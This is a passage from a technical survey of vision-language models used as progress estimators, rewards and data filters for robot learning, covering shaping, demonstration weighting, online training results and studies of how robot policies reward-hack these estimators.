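They tested this with potentials from an unmodified Qwen3-VL-32B, which placed each moment on a list of milestones written in advance. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with training on the final outcome alone, across all six combinations of agent and environment. The outcome-only version also differs in giving every action in an attempt the same credit, so the comparison does not show whether giving up the guarantee was worthwhile. The agents also worked with text, where a milestone such as picking up an object is far easier to verify than a half-folded sleeve on camera.

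### Wrong estimates in practice

Müller and Kudenko compared using a VLM-based score as a potential with using it directly as a reward. Their VLM picks which of two images is closer to the goal, rather than giving a percentage, and a small network learns a score from these choices. In the main comparison, on five simulated tasks, adding the score directly to the success reward helped about as much as shaping on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. Because the episodes had a fixed length, succeeding did not stop the agent from collecting further reward, so the VLM's wrong choices are the more likely cause of the interference.

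Those choices were often wrong. In the button-pressing task, only 59% were correct, yet shaping led to the best policy faster than a hand-written dense reward did. In the door-opening and drawer-opening tasks, the VLM did no better than chance, but shaping still worked slightly better than the success reward alone. In another test on the door task, the researchers replaced the VLM with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. When every choice was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first but still learned the task. Clear improvements began at about 60% accuracy.

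Liang and colleagues, in contrast, argue that shaping is the most demanding use of a reward model, since training pushes the policy toward situations where the score doesn't match real progress. Both views can be right. In a simulator, a reliable success signal and plenty of practice will eventually correct for a bad potential. On a real robot, practice is limited, and if the VLM also judges success, nothing in the reward corrects its mistakes.

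When the success signal is reliable, the time saved by shaping depends on the quality of the potential. Nie and colleagues used the standard formula with Event2Reward, after adapting the model to each task. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, the average success rate on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0%, compared with 23.3% with the success reward alone.

### The cost of asking

A robot that acts 50 times a second cannot wait for a VLM at every step. One solution is to query the model every k steps and pay a single bonus for the whole stretch,

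γ^k Φ(s_(t+k)) − Φ(s_t),

which telescopes in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues instead interpolate the rewards between queries. Either way, the reward for a step arrives only after the next query, but this is no obstacle for algorithms that store their experience and learn from it later.

The total number of queries can still be a problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues' robot needed about 150 attempts to learn a task, or roughly an hour of practice. Thirty estimates per attempt would require 4,500 calls. GPT-5 took nine seconds per frame with step-by-step prompting, so running those calls one after another would take over 11 hours. GVL would need only 150 calls, one per attempt, but its scores depend on the batch.

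Müller and Kudenko's approach avoids most of this computation. The VLM labels 20 pairs of images at a time, and the small network supplies the potential at every step. The network scores each image on its own, so the score does not depend on the other images in a batch or vary between queries. It therefore meets the conditions for a potential better than the VLM's own answers do. But the network cannot tell repeated states apart unless its input includes the history.

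## Filtering and weighting recorded data with progress estimates

Progress estimates can help train a policy that learns by copying recordings, even though such a policy does not need a live reward. They can show which datasets to include, which attempts to keep and which movements to emphasise. GVL suits this work because the whole recording is already available.

### Ranking datasets

Large robot policies learn from mixtures of many datasets, and their developers often choose the mixture by watching a few videos. Ma and colleagues propose choosing it by the average VOC of a sample from each dataset. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20 recordings per dataset, the average was 0.74 for RT-1, −0.01 for DROID and −0.85 for RoboNet. This order fits the known strengths and weaknesses of the three datasets. Earlier work also found that leaving DROID out of the training data improved a large robot policy.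 But Ma and colleagues did not train a policy on a mixture chosen by VOC, so the benefit of the ranking is untested.

The ranking also depends on the model. RoboNet averaged 0.24 with GPT-4o. D3Field, a dataset from the University of Illinois, was fifth from the bottom with Gemini, at −0.70, but near the middle with GPT-4o, at 0.54. Failed replies, which count as −1, probably explain much of the difference. For example, seventeen failed replies and three recordings with a VOC of 0 would average −0.85. One dataset averaged −1.00 with both models, almost certainly because every reply failed. When Schroeder and colleagues reran the test, that dataset scored −0.23 with Gemini and −0.30 with GPT-4o.

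Small differences in rank mean little. Dobb-E, a set of household recordings, scored slightly higher than Bridge in both Gemini runs, but 0.09 lower when Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4o.

### Finding problems in shared recordings

VOC may be more useful for finding recordings that a person should check. Budzianowski and colleagues tried this on some of the more than 13,000 robot datasets that people had shared on the Hugging Face website. They describe several kinds of problem:

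- **Unclear goal:** a toy excavator has to dig up grass and dump it in a truck, but the instruction does not specify how much. The estimates often fall when they should rise.
- **Several valid targets:** a robot has to move a vial to "another pocket", and there are several to choose from.
- **Poor images:** a robot moves chess pieces from a red circle to a blue one, but the lighting often blinds the camera on its arm. The model also seems not to understand what the circles mean.
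- **One odd recording:** a dataset of 150 recordings has a high VOC overall, but the progress curve of one recording looks quite different from the rest.

These are selected examples, so they do not show how many bad recordings the method misses or how many good ones it flags. A low score can also come from the model misjudging a good recording. On the group's own recordings of electronics assembly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well only when the prompt included solved examples, so a filter without them would have thrown out usable data. Budzianowski and colleagues call a high VOC necessary but not sufficient for good data, but the assembly results suggest that it is not strictly necessary.

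### Keeping the successful attempts

When a robot collects its own data, many attempts fail, and a policy that copies all of them also learns the failures. Ma and colleagues kept only attempts with a VOC above 0.5. They tested this on the six simulated tasks from their shuffling experiment, with 1,000 attempts per task, about half of them successful. For comparison, they showed Gemini the whole video and asked directly whether the attempt had succeeded.

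In the table, precision is the share of kept attempts that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the filter kept.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, no example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GVL, one solved example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Direct question | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Direct question with written reasoning | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

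The precision of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, a recall of 0.73 means the filter kept about 37 successes. If those were only a third of the attempts it kept, it would have kept about 111 attempts, more than the total. The published precision and recall columns may be swapped. Switching them makes the accuracy calculated from each of the four rows fall within 0.02 of the reported value, and it fits the paper's remark that the model tended to answer "failure". In that case, the main error with the direct question was rejecting successes, not accepting failures. The swap would not change GVL's advantage in accuracy.

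Policies trained on the attempts kept after filtering with GVL also did better than those trained on all the data, at every VOC cut-off from 0 to 0.75. Performance dipped slightly at 0.75, where little data remained. Filtering with the direct question often made the policy worse. These results are for 2024 models, and a current model would probably answer the direct question much better.

### Why a failed attempt can score high

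VOC measures whether the estimates rise over time, not whether they reach 100%. Suppose a robot folds a dress steadily for the first 20 of 30 sampled frames, then stops with the dress only partly folded. A perfect estimator would give the last ten frames the same value, and the VOC would still be 0.98.

A late accident is almost as easy to miss. If the robot drops the dress just before the end and progress falls almost to 0 in the last two frames, VOC is still 0.65. VOC falls just below 0.5 only when the accident affects the last three frames, or about six seconds of a one-minute recording.

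These examples assume perfect estimates. GVL's actual estimates make the problem worse because they tend to rise with the frame number even in bad attempts. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.71, which implies that the filter kept about 29% of the failures.

Requiring a high final estimate as well would catch the unfinished dress and the late drop, but the VOC cut-off would still reject some good recordings. A successful attempt with several identical scoops can have a low VOC because the scene repeats, and one with a mistake and a repair can score lower because the progress estimate correctly drops. Repairs are useful training data because a policy trained without them has no examples of how to recover.

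### Comparing GVL and TOPReward as filters

Chen and colleagues compared GVL and TOPReward on 279 real attempts. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.728 for GVL and 0.939 for TOPReward. The trained model Robometer reached 0.930.

The comparison favors TOPReward, whose score here also uses a separate yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues rescale each of the score's two parts by its average and spread over all the attempts in the test, then add them. This is fine for sorting a finished dataset, but each attempt's score depends on the others, so a cut-off chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

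Results on other data are weaker. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on attempts of mixed quality in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld. It reports Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If τ counts only pairs of one success and one failure, as the perfect scores of 1.00 on some sets of tasks suggest, then (τ + 1)/2 is comparable with the area under the curve.

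| Attempts | GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | GVL, GPT-5 | TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 279 real attempts | 0.73 | not tested | 0.94 |
| LIBERO | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| MetaWorld | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score 0.5. On RoboValue's success test, where the failures are subtle, TOPReward scored 0.67 with the same model. The 0.94 is therefore closer to a best case than to what one should expect on a new dataset. Labelling a few dozen attempts by hand would show how well the filter works on that dataset and where to set the cut-off.

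### Weighting single movements

A successful recording can still contain clumsy movements. Instead of discarding the recording, a designer can make the policy copy the useful parts more strongly. Ordinary copying, called behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy π to make each recorded action a_k likely, given the observation o_k. Advantage-weighted regression multiplies each action's contribution by a weight. The version used by Ma and colleagues minimises

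L = −E[exp(τ(v_(k+1) − v_k)) · log π(a_k | o_k)],

where v is the GVL estimate, E is the average over the recorded data and τ sets how strongly progress affects the weight. With τ = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary copying. Here is an invented example with τ = 10:

| Movement | Progress before | Progress after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a fold | 0.20 | 0.27 | exp(0.7) ≈ 2.0 |
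| Holds still | 0.27 | 0.27 | exp(0) = 1 |
| Loses the hem | 0.27 | 0.15 | exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.3 |

The fold counts nearly seven times as much as the slip. The weight is never negative, so the policy still copies the slip a little instead of learning to avoid it.

Chen and colleagues use almost the same rule with TOPReward's raw score r:

weight = min{exp(0.2(r_k − r_(k−1))), 2}.

Since r is a logarithm, the weight is the fifth root of the ratio of the new probability of "True" to the old one. If the probability rises tenfold, the weight is 1.6, and if it falls to a tenth, the weight is 0.63. The probability has to rise 32-fold for the weight to reach the cap of 2.

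A stricter approach removes weak movements completely. *RynnValue* (2026) uses a trained progress model to keep only frames followed by a net short-term gain in progress. Estimation errors do more harm under this approach, because the filter discards a good movement if its estimate is wrong.

### Results on real robots

Ma and colleagues tested their weighting on seven two-armed tasks with ten trials each. All the recordings were successful, and GVL's prompt included one solved example. Some scores are fractions, presumably because of partial credit.

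| Task | Ordinary copying | With GVL weights | Average VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl in a rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over a banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Close a laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Open a drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Hand over a pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Fold a dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Total out of 70 | 37.5 | 40.2 | |

Four tasks improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. The two that got worse had the lowest VOC, and Ma and colleagues conclude that weighting helps when the estimates are good. The rank correlation between VOC and improvement is 0.64 across all seven tasks, but only 0.1 among the five that didn't get worse. The results support avoiding the method when VOC is close to 0, but they don't support using VOC to predict how much the method will help.

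Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward weights on six tasks with a cheap single robot arm. They collected 50 demonstrations per task and scored each trial by the share of subtasks completed, so the maximum total over ten trials is 10.

| Task | Ordinary copying | With TOPReward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place a toy car in a box | 2 | 3 |
| Stack a red cube on a green one | 1 | 2.33 |
| Put a pen in a cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
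| Place a doll in a box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up a cube | 7 | 10 |
| Put a cube in a cup | 6 | 9 |
| Total out of 60 | 28.7 | 40.7 |

Performance improved on every task. The totals do not show that TOPReward gives better weights than GVL, because the robots, tasks, starting policies and scoring all differ.

### What ten trials can show

A policy that succeeds half the time will average 5 successes in 10 trials, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The difference between two such policies has a standard deviation of 2.2, so a gap of 2 or 3 successes on one task is weak evidence that one policy is better. Even the doll's improvement from 7 to 10 could be luck. If the two policies were equally good and three of the 20 trials failed, all three failures would come from the same policy about 21% of the time.

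Totals are more informative. For the GVL experiment, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the gain of 2.7 could easily be due to chance. For TOPReward, the standard deviation is at most about 4.3, and the gain of 12 is nearly three times that.

More trials would still not show whether training the same policy again would give a different result. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, measured this variation with 1,200 simulated trials per policy and three training runs. One of their methods labels each recording with a quality grade from 1 to 5 and requests grade 5 when the robot acts. In the first run with a small policy called SmolVLA, this method raised the success rate from 5.1% to 8.8%, a relative gain of 74%. Over three runs, the average relative gain was 23%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage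 points.

The same study helps show how much weighting can achieve without a VLM's visual errors, because Yan and colleagues calculated progress from the simulator's record of positions and contacts. They used the weight exp(10Δ), capped at 2, where Δ is the change in progress over ten frames. In the first run, this improved success by only 0.67 and 0.50 percentage points for two of the three policies. They applied the weighting to an early stage of training on 5,000 demonstrations, and later training on the target tasks may have hidden some of its effect. Weighting the target demonstrations directly could produce larger gains.

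The results also depended on how progress was defined. An object's progress does not change until the gripper touches it, so a purposeful approach can look like hesitation. Yan and colleagues therefore also tried a measure that scores the approach separately. With this measure, keeping the better half of the ten-frame stretches beat keeping a random half by about 3 percentage points for both policies. With the simpler measure, the same filtering helped one policy by 3.2 points and hurt the other by 3.0.

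Larger gains are possible when the recordings contain many mistakes and the estimates detect them. Weights from ReTVL, the model that Qin and colleagues trained on marked retries, nearly doubled the success rate compared with ordinary copying, in 20 trials on each of four tasks. These weights increase linearly with the gain in progress instead of exponentially, from 0 for a gain two standard deviations below average to 0.5 for an average gain. On test recordings, ReTVL gave movements that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.11, while a value model in the style of π∗0.6 gave them 0.54.

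### Why errors do less harm in recorded data

With recorded data, the policy never acts to increase the progress estimate, so it cannot seek out situations that the model scores too highly. A robot practising online can find and repeat such situations, which is how reward hacking starts. Weighting only changes how strongly the policy copies movements already in the data. If all the recordings are successful, the policy still copies parts of successful attempts even when the weights are badly chosen.

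If a progress estimate only tracks elapsed time, it rises by the same amount at every step. Every movement then gets the same weight, so the weighting has no effect and the result is ordinary behavior cloning.

Random errors mostly waste data. With the same independent 5-point errors as in the shaping example, the difference between two estimates is typically off by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. At τ = 10, an error of that size doubles or halves the weight. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the quality of the movement, they do not favor bad movements on average, but the uneven weights reduce the effective sample size to about exp(−(10 × 0.071)²) ≈ 60% of the original. A smaller τ or a cap on the weights reduces this loss.

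Consistent errors are more harmful. For example, TOPReward often fails to lower its score after a mistake, so weights based on it could make a policy more likely to copy the movements that led to the mistake. Capping the weights limits how much any one movement can count. Because the data are fixed, a person can also watch the movements with the highest weights before training begins.

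## Training a policy online on the estimates

When a robot practises with progress estimates as its reward, its policy changes in whatever way raises the estimates, which makes reward hacking possible. Schroeder and colleagues' SOLE-R1 paper has the most direct test of prompted estimates, because the estimates were the only reward the robots received.

### Starting from random movements

The experiments covered 40 tasks, 34 in four simulators and six on a real robot arm. The tasks included opening a drawer, turning off a stove and picking up a can. Each policy began with random movements and had no demonstrations, no success signal and no tuning for the task. The rewards came from GPT-5, two Gemini models, SOLE-R1 or one of seven other methods, including TOPReward. SOLE-R1 is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Schroeder and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.2 million progress estimates with written explanations,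 along with more general data.

The policy was trained with DrQv2, except on the real robot and one simulator, which used a closely matched version of a similar method, Soft Actor-Critic. Both methods train a critic network to predict future reward and an actor network to choose movements that the critic rates highly. Both store past steps, so the rewards can arrive late. The policy received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, plus the robot's own position readings.

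The reward at step t was

r_t = ψ · clip(p_t, −c, c),

where p_t is the estimated progress in percent, clip keeps it between −c and c, and ψ sets the scale. This rewards the level of progress, which worked well enough that Schroeder and colleagues did not need the potential-based shaping they also tried. No success signal ended an attempt early, so a robot that finished quickly kept earning the full reward. With the real robot's discount factor of 0.9 and attempts of 20 steps, shaping alone would have given the final estimate a weight of only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 in the total.

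The real robot moved once a second and made about 1,500 movements an hour, enough for 75 attempts. SOLE-R1 scored every frame, and its experiments ended after two hours. GPT-5 and Gemini scored only every second frame but took more than twice as long, so some of their experiments lasted five hours. They also received images from only the external camera, because when one picture combined both cameras' views, their output sometimes described several robots.

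Each simulated task had three training runs and each real task had one. The final test was usually 20 attempts in simulation or 10 on the real robot. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, so lifting a can and immediately dropping it still counted.

Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks when trained on SOLE-R1's estimates, on 7 with GPT-5's, and on 5 with Gemini's. The robots learned almost nothing from methods that give a score without written reasoning, including TOPReward, except on four tasks in the Meta-World simulator, where three trained reward models led to success rates above 40%.

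Learning seven tasks from random movements, with only the estimates as feedback, is an achievement for a general-purpose model, but the method is far from reliable. SOLE-R1 did better partly because much of the work was similar to what it had seen in training. Its training videos included simulated robots opening drawers and doors, pressing microwave buttons and moving objects around a kitchen, although the test scenes and many of the robots were new to it.

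### Perceived and true success

To find out why the other policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success on each task. Perceived success is the highest progress estimate in an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest reward from the simulator or an external measurement, averaged the same way.

High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. For example, a policy might learn to hide a dress's loose sleeve from the camera, so that the model estimates 95% progress when the true figure is 40%. If the gripper instead hovers over the dress and the estimate never rises above 5%, the estimate is accurate but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues call this a signal-limited failure.

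With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, training failed mainly through reward hacking, while most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. In many of these signal-limited failures, SOLE-R1's estimates also correlated poorly with the true reward. The robot hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept grasping the same thing, and its reward hardly changed.

The comparison has a weakness, because perceived success depends on the single highest estimate in each attempt. If a model occasionally gives an estimate that is far too high, perceived success could be high even if the policy had learned nothing. Comparing the estimates at the start and end of training would show how much of the increase came from the policy exploiting the model.

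### What the models got wrong

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. They do not report how many attempts came from each model, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
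| Gave credit for nearness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Brief events, such as a latch opening or a finger touching a button, can happen between two queries or change only a few pixels. The estimate then stays flat even though the robot has made progress. The object's state can also be unclear, for example when only one camera shows whether a plug is fully inserted. SOLE-R1 tends to give low estimates in such cases, which makes it harder to exploit but means that a robot that almost succeeds isn't rewarded for getting close.

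SOLE-R1 usually gave moderate scores when a gripper had reached a handle without pulling it, or held an object over the right spot without releasing it. Even moderate credit for nearness or alignment could draw a policy towards hovering.

The most common error of the prompted models was to report success when the images contradicted it. They mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for a lifted one, or a gripper beside an object for a completed grasp. The policies in these experiments learned to arrange the scene to produce such images, so that the model confidently reported success. False reports of success and credit for nearness together made up 60% of GPT-5's errors and 24% of SOLE-R1's.

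### What makes an estimator harder to exploit

SOLE-R1's training data included failures. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random movements into expert demonstrations at different points, then either stopped the recording or let the robot recover. For picking and placing, they divided the data equally among seven stages, from never approaching the object to putting it in the right place. They calculated progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal.

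They then trained a version without these failures. It still learned from expert videos with randomly reversed sections, but reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed clips are therefore a poor substitute for real failures in online training too.

Removing the written reasoning instead made the estimates flatter and noisier, with long plateaus, and they often missed small but important changes such as the fingers closing around an object. More of the failures were signal-limited. Policies trained with a third version, which lacked the general training data on spatial relations and differences between images, succeeded less often and could exploit it more easily, for instance by partly hiding an object so that it looked grasped.

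GPT-5 and Gemini also wrote down their reasoning before each estimate, and policies still exploited them, so reasoning alone gives little protection. The ablations suggest that exposure to failed attempts matters more. A prompt can include a few examples of failure, but no one has shown that this prevents reward hacking during online training.

### Starting from a trained policy

Progress is easier to estimate when the policy already succeeds in some attempts, because the robot no longer needs a reward for its first clumsy approach and its attempts look more like the videos a VLM was trained on. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the robot policy π0.5 that had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 55.6% of attempts in the ManiSkill3 simulator. They used one of several rewards to improve it with PPO, an algorithm that changes a policy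 in small steps.

The researchers made their reward models, called LRMs, by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on videos from 24 sources, none of them ManiSkill3. They also gave the original Qwen3-VL-8B the same prompts. The program queried the model every ten steps and reused its latest answer as the reward for the steps in between.

| Reward during training | Success rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 |
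| LRM, progress | 58.9 |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, whether the task is complete | 57.6 |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4 |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, progress | 54.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4 |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which of two frames is closer to the goal | 53.3 |
| TOPReward | 51.1 |

Training on the untuned model's progress estimates left the policy slightly worse, and training on TOPReward lowered its success rate by 4.6 points. However, Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, and the same policy's success rate varied by one to three points across repeated tests. TOPReward probably did make that policy worse, but a second training run might have given a different result. Even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points, so the experiment left little room for any reward to improve the policy.

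The untuned model did better with the simpler question of whether the task was complete. A reward based on that answer is sparse, but a policy that succeeds more than half the time receives it often enough to learn from it.

The study also shows that accuracy on general video can be a poor predictor of usefulness. The LRM's progress estimates on held-out frames were off by 30 points on average. Always answering 50% would have been off by only about 27 if the frames were evenly spread over each video. Yet on the starting policy's attempts in ManiSkill3, its estimates correlated with the simulator's measure of progress at an average of 0.58 within each attempt.

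Each training run covered about 768,000 steps and therefore needed about 76,800 queries. Answering them one at a time would take the untuned Qwen model about nine hours at 0.41 seconds per query, and GPT-5 eight days at the speed Schroeder and colleagues measured. Running many queries at once would take less time but cost the same.

Wu and colleagues also tried a single round of practice on real robots. They collected 60 attempts per task, scored them, and trained the policy to copy the best ones. The table gives the number of successes in 60 test trials:

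| Task | Before | After selection by untuned Qwen3-VL-8B | After selection by the LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The untuned model produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Whether its estimates help depends on the task, so a good result with tissues is no reason to expect one with drawers.

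### Longer household tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested R²VLM, the model that keeps a written list of completed steps, as a reward in the simulated homes of ALFRED. They started from SPRINT, a pretrained policy that follows instructions, and trained it online for 50,000 steps. The reward for each action was the change in estimated progress. They compared this with the same reward from untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and with a sparse reward of 1 for each finished step. The table shows the average number of steps completed:

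| Reward during training | 2-step tasks | 3-step tasks | 4-step tasks | 5-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained policy) | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.25 | 3.31 |
| 1 per finished step | 1.30 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 2.61 |
| R²VLM | 1.65 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 3.38 |

Training on the untuned model's estimates improved the policy on two-step tasks and made it worse on all the longer ones, as expected from an estimator that fails to track what the robot has done. But the sparse reward, which was correct, also made the policy slightly worse, so some of the decline may come from the training itself. The 50,000 training steps may be too few to learn from a new reward without losing older skills.

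R²VLM improved the policy at every task length, and the share of whole tasks completed rose from 42% to 50%. R²VLM had the advantage of being fine-tuned on ALFRED videos. Most of the published rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests the test had only about 20 tasks per length. The rise from 55% to 70% on two-step tasks would then mean three more tasks completed.

### Adding a success signal

Nie and colleagues made the problem easier in three ways when they tested Event2Reward. The robot received a reliable reward for success, with the progress estimates added as potential-based shaping. In simulation, a frozen π0.5 policy supplied the basic movements and the robot learned only corrections to them. They had also trained the reward model on recordings of the target tasks, 200 for each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

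Across these 40 tasks, the average success rate was 62.5% with Event2Reward and 44.4% with the success reward alone. On three real object-handling tasks, half an hour of training with Event2Reward brought the policy's success rate to 90.0%, compared with 66.7% for the success reward alone.

Shaping did not always help. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, adding estimates from Robometer lowered the success rate from 66.4% to 56.4%, probably because the robots had too few steps to correct for bad estimates.

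Policies succeeded much more often when the reward model had learned to recognize when progress stalls or falls. On four long tasks, Nie and colleagues trained the same reward model with different labels and measured the policy's average success rate during training. It was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% when they added comparisons around real mistakes. Adding human-style preferences between whole attempts instead gave 19.4%, no better than time labels alone. Such a preference can mark an attempt as worse without showing which movement made it worse.

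### Newer prompted models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are older than the models that did well on RoboValue, so the results with Schroeder and colleagues' prompts may understate what current models can do. *D&A* (2026) provides some newer evidence. Its method separates describing the robot's behavior from assessing it, and uses the resulting progress score directly as the reward. The online test used Gemini 3 Flash as the base model, without fine-tuning.

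The robot started with π0, a pretrained policy, and learned through DSRL. This method keeps the policy's parameters fixed and learns which random noise to feed into it, since different noise produces different movements. In one task, the robot had to handle a banana while an ice-cream cone was also in the scene. It received a high reward for handling the banana and none for attempts that went to the cone. The success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes.

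This result is encouraging, but the policy could already perform the movements and mainly had to learn which object to choose. In a harder steering test, Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1 to guide a pretrained policy that had been given an ambiguous instruction in a cluttered scene. The success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while a sparse reward did not help.

The online studies differ in how much help the robot and the estimator received:

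| Study | Starting policy | Success signal | Estimator trained on the target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, main test | Random | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Trained on demonstrations | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained | No | R²VLM trained on similar tasks |
| Nie and colleagues | Pretrained in most tests | Yes | Yes |
| *D&A* | Pretrained | No | No |

On recorded videos, the strongest version of *D&A*, which used GPT-6 Astra, beat every other method on all of the paper's benchmarks. Even the version with Gemini 3 Flash outperformed SOLE-R1. Liang and colleagues found that SOLE-R1 detected 49% of real losses of progress, but only 15% of the losses it reported were real. With pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol detected fewer losses, but its reports were about twice as likely to be real. On these figures, a current prompted model might well replace SOLE-R1 as a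 reward. But someone would have to repeat the test from random movements to find out whether policies would exploit the prompted model.

### When success and reward hacking rise together

A rising success rate does not rule out reward hacking. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They continued its training with different rewards and counted how often each outcome occurred:

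| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would have made Robometer look like a good reward. Luo and colleagues also saw the problem on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer.

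The usual check on the reward model would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer had a 0.85 chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, but only a 0.54 chance when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. Most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. This limits a finding in *RoboReward* (2026) that reward models with better accuracy on recorded attempts also train better policies, because high average accuracy can hide the one error that a policy will exploit.

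The mathematics explains why the wrong drawer becomes more common even if it scores below the right one. Many algorithms reward the policy while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. Suppose outcome k makes up a share p_k of the initial attempts and always earns the score R_k. The best policy under this penalty then produces it with the share

q_k = p_k exp(R_k/β) / Σ_j p_j exp(R_j/β),

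where β is the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all outcomes. Here is an invented example with β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 21% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.20 | 51% |

Training makes the policy more likely to open either drawer and less likely to repeat the low-scoring attempts. It would reduce wrong-drawer failures only if they scored below the attempts that could replace them.

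This allows a quick test before training, which is to run the initial policy, sort its attempts by outcome and compare the average scores. If one kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with, it will probably become more common during training. Luo and colleagues tried this in nine studies, and their predictions were right in all of them. In a stacking task, they predicted which of three object arrangements would cause trouble, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%.

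They also found a fix for training in simulation. Before scoring an attempt, the program re-renders the frames with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

Luo and colleagues did not test prompted models, but such models probably have the same weakness, since even GPT-6.1 Sol often failed to detect a wrong object in RoboValue. A prompted reward therefore needs this test whenever the scene contains a second drawer, cube or cup that the robot could mistake for the right one.
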